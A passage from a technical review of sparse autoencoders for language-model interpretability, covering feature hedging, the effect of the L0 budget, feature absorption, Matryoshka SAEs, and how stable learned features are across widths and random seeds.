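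When the latent is off, the SAE outputs only its decoder bias, so the best bias is the average activation without f₁. This average is P(f₀ given not f₁) times f₀. When the latent is on, the SAE outputs the bias plus the decoder vector. The best value for that sum is the average activation with f₁, which is f₁ plus P(f₀ given f₁) times f₀. Subtracting the bias gives the best decoder vector:

f₁ + (P(f₀ given f₁) − P(f₀ given not f₁)) f₀

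If f₀ is present on 60% of the tokens with f₁ and 30% of the tokens without it, the best decoder vector is f₁ + 0.3f₀. If the percentages are reversed, the best vector is f₁ − 0.3f₀.

Suppose that f₁ is present on 40% of tokens. In the first case, f₀ is then present on 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 42% of tokens. If the decoder vector is exactly f₁, the SAE can only put the average of f₀ into the bias, which leaves an error of 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244. Mixing lowers the error to 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.222. In general, mixing reduces the error by P(f₁) × (1 − P(f₁)) times the square of the difference between the probability of f₀ when f₁ is present and when it is absent, so some mixing helps whenever the features are correlated, however weakly.

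### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave this effect its name and studied it in SAEs with too few latents. They first trained SAEs with a single latent on two features and varied how often the features occurred together:

| Relation between the features | P(f₀ given f₁) | P(f₀ given not f₁) | Share of f₀ by the formula | Mixing in the trained latent |
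|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| f₀ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

In the independent case, the decoder bias contained 0.2 of f₀, as the derivation predicts. In the second row, the trained latent contained slightly more of f₀ than the formula gives. The formula assumes the latent's value is always 1, but the trained encoder also mixed the features, which makes a share of about 0.24 optimal.

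A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated and could occur separately. In that case, an encoder row that contains some of f₀ also makes the latent fire when f₀ occurs alone, which increases the L1 penalty. When f₀ occurs only with f₁, or when the mixing is negative, the latent doesn't fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage the mixing. Adding a second latent removed the mixing in both correlated cases, even with a weak penalty.

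The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536.

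In one case, a single added latent came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. One would expect this overlap between a general feature and one of its common uses.

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a general latent stops firing when a more specific one fires. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making small inner dictionaries reconstruct the activation on their own, but those inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow. For a general feature and its special cases, hedging and absorption cause errors of opposite sign in the encoder. In a toy example with three equally common special cases, Chanin and colleagues made the errors nearly cancel by giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25. When the special cases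 differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them.

Changing L0 from about 5 to 200 had only a minor effect on hedging in this study. However, the test detects mixing that extra latents can undo, so it could easily miss mixing between features that already have their own latents.

### Too small a budget

When a budget stops a feature's latent from firing, the feature is missing from the reconstruction, just as if it had no latent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether this also causes mixing. They used toy models in which they knew every feature, and therefore the "true L0", the average number of features present.

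The smaller model had five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary by adding a positive component of the first feature to each of the latents for the other four.

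The same latents gained a negative component when the correlation was −0.4 and no extra component when there was no correlation. Mixing grew steadily as L0 fell, and the latents hardly resembled the features once L0 was below 1.7.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Increasing this latent to steer the model would also push the model along minus "Harry Potter", a direction that may not mean anything. They suspect that this helps explain why steering with SAEs often works poorly, but they did not test it.

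The larger model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were affected most. But this SAE reconstructed the activations much better than the correct dictionary did when also limited to an L0 of 5, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88.

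A trade-off curve would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one at every L0 under 11. This is a stronger objection to such curves than the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE, because here the width is exactly right and the L0 is only somewhat too low. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. Under their own toy assumptions, they showed that restricting an SAE to monosemantic latents increases both its error and the number of latents it uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found, in the larger synthetic tests of *SynthSAEBench*, that the design with the best features did not have the best reconstruction.

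### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that, for TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE is allowed to use. Training can therefore move an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts near it.

The proof compares a small gain with a much smaller cost. Suppose that f₀ and f₁ are both present with strength 1, but the budget lets only the latent for f₁ fire. With the correct dictionary, the error is 1, because the reconstruction leaves out f₀ entirely. Now tilt the latent slightly, so that it points along f₁ + εf₀. The error becomes

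(1 − ε)² / (1 + ε²)

which is 0.80 for ε = 0.1. When f₁ is present alone, the tilt raises the error from 0 to ε² / (1 + ε²), or about 0.01. (There is a similarly small cost when both latents fire.) Ignoring that second cost, a tilt of 0.1 pays off unless f₁ occurs alone more than 20 times as often as it crowds out f₀. With a tilt of 0.05, the ratio is 40. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the average error, and gradient descent will find it.

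The proof assumes that the SAE has no biases and that each encoder row equals its decoder direction, and it produces only positive mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that negatively correlated features reverse the sign, but this doesn't follow from the proof, because the gain there depends on the product of two positive strengths. The theorem would also predict mixing between uncorrelated features, but none occurred in the five-feature experiment.

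The decoder bias probably explains the difference. In the two-feature derivation at the start of this section, the bias accounts for the usual level of f₀, so the latent only has to account for how that level changes when f₁ is present, and this change can be positive, negative or zero. The experiments match the derivation better than the theorem, though the derivation and the theorem both imply that too low an L0 distorts the dictionary when features are correlated.

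### Too large a budget

With an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature model, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures. A large budget causes a different problem from a small one. It no longer excludes wrong dictionaries. Suppose an SAE's two latents point along f₁ − 0.3f₀ and f₀ − 0.3f₁. If both can fire, 1.10 times the first plus 0.33 times the second rebuilds f₁ exactly. The correct dictionary would also have zero error, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favour either. If only one latent could fire when one feature is present, the wrong dictionary would have a higher error.

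This difference affects what happens when the budget changes during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to the correct value of 11. It learned the correct features. They started another with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, and many of its latents were still wrong at the end. They suggest that a small budget pushes the SAE into a local minimum that is hard to leave, and that a large budget does not. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it therefore seems safer, as in Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe.

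The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. They still contained parts of the other 25 features, as expected from hedging in a narrow SAE.

### Estimating the right L0 from the dictionary

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their decoder directions should overlap. For example, if f₀, f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, then f₁ + 0.3f₀ and f₂ + 0.3f₀ have a cosine similarity of 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.08. The researchers measured this overlap with *decoder pairwise cosine similarity*, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Taking absolute values stops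 positive and negative overlaps from cancelling.

In the 50-feature model, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly 11 when the 50 features shared only 40 dimensions and so overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way, and their L0 settled close to 11 across a wide range of penalty weights.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity in Llama had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. In layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200.

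As a check, they measured the accuracy of k-sparse probes, which are classifiers trained on labeled data using only k latents. On over 100 tasks collected by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, accuracy peaked near the same bend. The similarity measure doesn't use labels, so this agreement is useful evidence.

If an L0 of about 200 is right for these models, most published SAEs activate too few latents. Many of those on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) partly supports allowing more active latents. Among values of K from 40 to 320, its new type of SAE always did best at 320 on one set of probing tasks, but not always on the benchmark suite SAEBench.

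Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge several limits of their measure. Where the curve is flat, the measure can rule out an L0 that is clearly too low but can't identify the best one. It matches probing accuracy less well at high L0. Using it requires training a series of SAEs, and an attempt to adjust L0 automatically worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in real ones. The tests covered only a few layers of two small models, and the theory assumes that features are linear. They recommend using the measure alongside others, and think it would be most valuable where labelled tasks don't exist, such as for models trained on biological or chemical data.

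Interpreting a low similarity is also difficult because the argument assumes that a model's features are nearly perpendicular. If a model represents related concepts along similar directions, an SAE that captured them correctly would have a higher average similarity. The match with probing suggests that this doesn't ruin the estimate at low L0, where the rise is steep, but it could easily affect the estimate along the flat part of the curve.

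### A larger budget with less reliable latents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a cost to larger budgets that the toy models don't show. They asked how often a latent that is active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it, and called this the latent's sensitivity. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with every combination of three widths and three budgets. The results for rare latents, averaged over the widths, were:

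| K | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Raising K from 32 to 128 cut sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points. Over the same range, the reconstruction error in the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Width made little difference to sensitivity, with averages within 1.9 points of one another.

The last column relates to Huang and colleagues' proposed explanation. They call a cutoff crowded if the Kth-largest encoder value exceeds the next one by less than 0.01. Suppose the values on one text are 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.15. The weakest selected latent exceeds the next one by 1.5 when K = 2, but by only 0.05 when K = 6. A small change in wording can then reverse their order. In their widest SAE with K = 128, 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on the paraphrase,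 compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

The effect can also occur without a cutoff based on rank. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, where latents close to their thresholds dropped out 62% of the time and those furthest above their thresholds dropped out 1.5% of the time. In TopK SAEs, some latents also drop out without being displaced by other latents. At large K, the Kth-largest value is often negative, so a latent can stay in the top K and still end up at zero.

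This experiment has several weaknesses as evidence against a large K:

- The SAEs learned from single tokens, but the test used the average activation over a whole text. With averages, a large K may mostly admit faint traces of individual words, which a paraphrase is supposed to change.
- "Rare" means firing on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. Latents fire more often when K is larger, so the rare latents at K = 128 are not necessarily the same ones as at K = 32. In one of the main settings, about three-quarters of the working latents fired too rarely to count even as rare.
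- A latent that fires on every text would have perfect sensitivity. In the widest SAE with K = 128, a separate measure showed rare latents staying active on 69% of true paraphrases, but also on 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts.
- Less training gave higher sensitivity. With K = 128, rare latents scored 0.79 after 200,000 training tokens and 0.59 after 10 million, although the error fell from 1.51 to 0.88.

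The last two points show that high sensitivity alone doesn't make a feature good. They also limit the value of a fix proposed by Huang and colleagues, a training penalty that applies when a latent active on a text falls below competing latents on the paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 points with almost no loss in reconstruction. But the latents also fired more often on unrelated paraphrases, so the gap between true and unrelated paraphrases hardly changed (0.238 before and 0.248 after). The penalty helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma.

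### Whether the studies conflict

An earlier study, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), found the opposite effect of L0 on sensitivity. Huang and colleagues adapted their definition of sensitivity from this study. Tian and colleagues showed a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. Human judges could not distinguish most of the new texts from real examples, even when the latent did not fire on them. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, average sensitivity rose slightly with L0 at a given width. Seven types of SAE in two models showed the same general trend, with more noise.

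The disagreement seems likely to come from the choice of examples. Ten of Tian and colleagues' 15 texts were those on which the latent fired most strongly, far above any cutoff, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every firing, including the weakest. A larger budget could make a latent better at detecting clear examples of its concept and also add many weak firings that disappear when the text is reworded. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, but this doesn't explain the disagreement, because latents firing on 0.5% of tokens would easily pass that filter.

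A third study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), compared how latents respond to changes in wording, language and script, using Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with small and large L0. The pattern was the same at small and large L0, although the SAEs with large L0 had larger and noisier sets of active latents.

The results on paraphrases don't contradict *Sparse but Wrong* either, because the two studies measure different parts of an SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test whether the decoder directions match single features, while Huang and colleagues test whether the encoder activates the same latents when the wording changes. An SAE could have perfect decoder directions and still detect faint features unreliably.

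Mixing might even raise sensitivity, because a latent that combines several related features has more ways to stay active when a paraphrase removes one of them. The higher scores at K = 32 could therefore be partly due to hedging. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could do so in a toy model by changing the inputs slightly and measuring sensitivity at budgets below, at and above the true L0. The paraphrase results are a good reason to distrust weak firings at large K, but they offer little support for choosing a small K.

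### Whether one L0 can suit every latent

A correct SAE must match the true L0, but matching it isn't sufficient, because L0 is a sum of firing rates and different sets of rates can have the same sum. In a toy model where two features occur on 10% and 1% of tokens, latents that fire on 6% and 5% of tokens give the correct L0 of 0.11, even though both latents are wrong.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this problem in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They measured how strongly activations project onto each latent's decoder direction. A latent that mixes many features should overlap a little with almost every activation, which spreads the projections out around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750, the peak around zero was narrower still, but a second group of very large projections had appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner and others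 more mixed, so an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

BatchTopK's single cutoff can't correct this directly, but JumpReLU's separate thresholds might. In the same layer, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high. Their decoder similarity was lowest at an L0 of around 250 to 300, compared with 200 for BatchTopK. So even with the same model, layer and data, the best L0 seems to depend on the type of SAE.

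It isn't clear that a language model has a single true L0. The toy models start from a fixed list of features, but in a language model, a line from a sonnet could count as "sonnet", "poem" and "literature", or only as "sonnet". A wider dictionary may have latents for all three and a narrower one only for "literature", so the two would need different numbers of active latents to describe the same line.

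## How the features change with dictionary size and random seed

The sonnet example is a case of *feature splitting*. When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace one broad one. For instance, the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found replaced a single latent in a narrower dictionary.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar pair in one of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. One latent fires on words that start with a lowercase l and another on words that start with a capital L, but no single latent covers both. This splitting is fairly harmless, because anyone who wants the broad concept can use both latents. But it suggests, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) acknowledges, that some of the extra latents in wide SAEs don't represent new concepts.

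### Absorption

Sometimes the broad latent remains but stops firing on inputs where a narrower latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues named this *feature absorption* and showed that rewarding sparsity causes it.

Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1 on the token "lion". Here are two dictionaries that rebuild every token exactly:

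| Dictionary | Direction of the "lion" latent | Latents active on "lion" | Latents active on other L words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | lion | 2 | 1 |
| Absorbed | lion + starts with L | 1 | 1 |

The table omits latents for other properties of these words. In the absorbed dictionary, the "lion" latent already includes the "starts with L" direction, so the general latent can stay off. This means one fewer active latent each time "lion" appears, without making the reconstruction worse. The general latent now represents "starts with L, unless the word is lion".

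With an L1 penalty, training can reach this solution gradually. Let the "lion" latent's direction be lion + δ × (starts with L), and let the encoder reduce the general latent by δ whenever "lion" is present. On the token "lion", the two latents then have the values 1 and 1 − δ. The reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1, but the sum of the values is 2 − δ, so the penalty keeps pushing δ up. (This lets the "lion" direction grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the sum still falls, from 2 to 1.41.)

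Absorption occurs even when every feature could have its own latent, whereas hedging comes from having too few latents or too small a budget. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, it showed the absorption in the table. Some absorption remained even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. On inputs containing both, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.

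The clearest example in a real model comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to represent "starts with S", but on the word "short" it doesn't fire, and a latent for "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe finds, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter more than switching off any other latent did, but it had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

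To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter a probe identified correctly but for which none of the SAE's latents for that letter activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe and mattered much more than the rest for naming the letter. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words whose first letter the probe identified correctly.

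They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it misses words whose general latent fires weakly and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also covers only first letters and roughly the first 17 layers, because in later layers the information has moved to another token. Absorption is a problem for anyone using a latent as a detector, because the latent's strongest examples look perfect and the cases it misses are hidden from anyone who doesn't already have labels.

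### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a remedy based on nested dictionaries. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, they used the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. Each of these groups has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

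loss = Σ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖², summed over the five values of m

The "lion" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with L" latent is in the smallest group and the "lion" latent comes later. The activation on "lion" is the sum of both directions. The small group's error is 1 if the "starts with L" latent fires, because the reconstruction leaves out only the "lion" part, and 2 if it stays off, because the reconstruction leaves out both parts. The full dictionary can reach zero error either way, so the total loss is lower when the "starts with L" latent fires.

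In tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. It also isolated concepts better, since removing the latents for one concept did less damage to others. As the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of the Matryoshka SAE's scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often got worse.

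At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance than the BatchTopK SAE (70% versus 72%). When the researchers spliced the reconstructions into the model, the prediction losses were about equal, at least at higher L0. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. Researchers also have to choose its cut-off points, and its small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that the same features will recur in another training run or at another L0.

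### Taking latents apart with a second SAE

Splitting and absorption raise the question of whether any width is the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued that no width is. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into others).

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE to it. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing some of that latent's information. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In a comparison of two SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding latents like these, including one that fired on the phrase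 "make sure", usually lowered the error.

Other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had merged concepts such as "blue" and "square" so that one latent was active instead of two.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the meta-latents used for one latent, it picked that latent's description out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

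This is good evidence that latents in wide SAEs share parts, but it is less clear that those parts are more fundamental. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so the list of parts leaves out much of the "Einstein" latent. Absorption could also explain why that latent includes "starts with a capital E", in which case the mixture may come from the sparsity penalty and not from the model. Leask and colleagues concluded that users should choose a width to suit their task. They studied two language models, with no dictionary wider than about 98,000 latents.

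### Retraining from another random start

If an SAE finds the model's own features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its decoder vector both led to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

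Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents when each had 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% when each had about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The unshared latents had lower description scores on average, but some were sensible. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which scored 0.87 out of 1, and the other run had no similar latent.

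SAEs trained from different random seeds shared fewer features as the width or K increased, and more with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs shared 2.2%, 16.9% and 28.9% of their latents with the reference, by the same strict definition. ReLU SAEs shared 28%, 41% and 47%. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents would reappear.

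These figures may overstate how well features match across different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

### Which latents recur

Some latents recur in far more training runs than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and K = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. The average latent recurred in 75% of runs. This is more than in Paulo and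 Belrose's experiments, but Gerasimov and colleagues used narrower SAEs and matched latents by their decoder vectors alone.

Other types of SAE gave different results:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Their descriptions were more often about spelling, such as a particular string of letters, while stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. They also mattered much less. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for the lower frequency, the reconstruction and the model's predictions suffered far less. (The latents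 that share out one dominant direction are an exception, being both important and unstable.)

More training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues think this is because some features are crowded into a few dimensions. Any two directions that are not parallel can describe every point in a plane, so if 20 features share a plane, different runs can cover it with different directions. In a synthetic example like this, the 20 crowded features recurred about 25% of the time, while 80 ordinary features almost always recurred.

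In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run occupied much the same region as those of another. But this region effectively spanned around 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. This is much less confined than a plane, so the explanation probably doesn't cover every unstable latent.

Researchers who can train several SAEs can also build a more stable dictionary by pooling the directions from every run, removing duplicates and keeping the directions that recur most often. After some further training, the pooled SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one.

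### Identifiable SAEs

A model is identifiable if enough data determines its parameters. For SAEs, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require that independent runs give nearly the same dictionary *and* nearly the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. A stable dictionary is not enough, because the same activation can have several equally good codes. They propose three causes of instability, with a remedy for each:

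- An SAE often spends two opposite latents on one quantity. The remedy is to keep the K values that are largest in absolute size, whether positive or negative.
- Latents that fire together may overlap too much for their values to be recoverable. The remedy is a penalty on this overlap. For two latents at 60° to each other, for example, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25.
- The one-step encoder leaves an amortisation gap. The remedy is an encoder that refines its answer in five steps.

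They added the remedies one after another, and measured the overlap of two runs' codes as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. The results for synthetic data and for Pythia-160M were:

| SAE | Code overlap, synthetic data | Code overlap, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
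| With negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, all three remedies together almost eliminate the instability. On the language model, allowing negative values helps, but the version with all three remedies is slightly less stable than an ordinary TopK SAE, even though it reconstructs best. Results on an image model are similar, except that the overlap penalty helps there.

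Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to training getting stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that real activations don't come from a fixed list of sparse features, in which case a better encoder has more ways to fit them. The synthetic test also favoured the new design because features in the synthetic data could have negative strengths, which an ordinary TopK SAE with one latent per feature cannot represent.

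### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that SAEs vary, but argue that this variation is to be expected if true features exist. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed list of directions, called atoms, with at most K active at once. They also assume that the atoms are spread out enough that each activation has only one such decomposition, much as in the Donoho–Elad condition.

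They used this to prove, and checked with the proof assistant Lean, that the list is unique if the atoms occur in enough combinations. No other dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K on some inputs. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for both. To describe a tree alone, this person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so would have done better with the words "tree" and "sidewalk".

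In practice an SAE has fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a *recovery principle*. Let p be how often an atom occurs, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary of m latents with a nearly optimal error and the right sparsity recovers every atom for which

p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more atoms, starting with the most common.

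This contradicts the usual view that features keep splitting. Absorption doesn't invalidate the result, for two reasons. First, an SAE with a fixed limit of K active latents and no further penalty gains nothing by using fewer. Second, the theory allows a specific feature to be stronger than its general one, whereas Chanin and colleagues' proof assumes that both always have the same strength. When the specific feature is stronger, an absorbing SAE would have to give the general latent a negative value, which it can't do.

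Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on 90 million texts, and raised K from 32 to 128 as the width grew.

**Latents in small SAEs should survive in all larger ones.** In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions in one model and 69% in the other had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. More common latents were more likely to survive.

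**SAEs trained on different data should share latents.** Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of datasets, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal component analysis. One of the pairs separated texts based on Wikipedia from the rest.

**Large SAEs should have both general and specific latents.** The researchers used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, the best latent identified the category most accurately in one of the two widest SAEs. In some cases a general latent disappeared and came back. For words starting with "a", the best general latent fired on these shares of the words with each beginning:

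| Width | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the middle row with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. If the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", an SAE with one latent learns something close to "pet". With two latents, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately. On this view, the Einstein latent is a molecule that a larger SAE would split into separate atoms.

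The dip at middle widths disappeared when the smaller SAEs used the same K as the largest. So in this case the splitting seems to come mainly from setting K too low, which fits the toy experiments on L0.

### What would reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement is about which latents to count. Peng and colleagues studied what happens to the common features that a small SAE finds first, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted every latent in a wide SAE, including the many rare ones. About 70% of 4,096 latents is roughly 2,900, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. All of these could be stable while most of the larger dictionary changed from run to run.

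The results also differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The 26–59% sharing across datasets is in the same range as the 30–42% across seeds. This much sharing looks high compared with principal component analysis, but low compared with the 100% one would expect from a complete list of true features.

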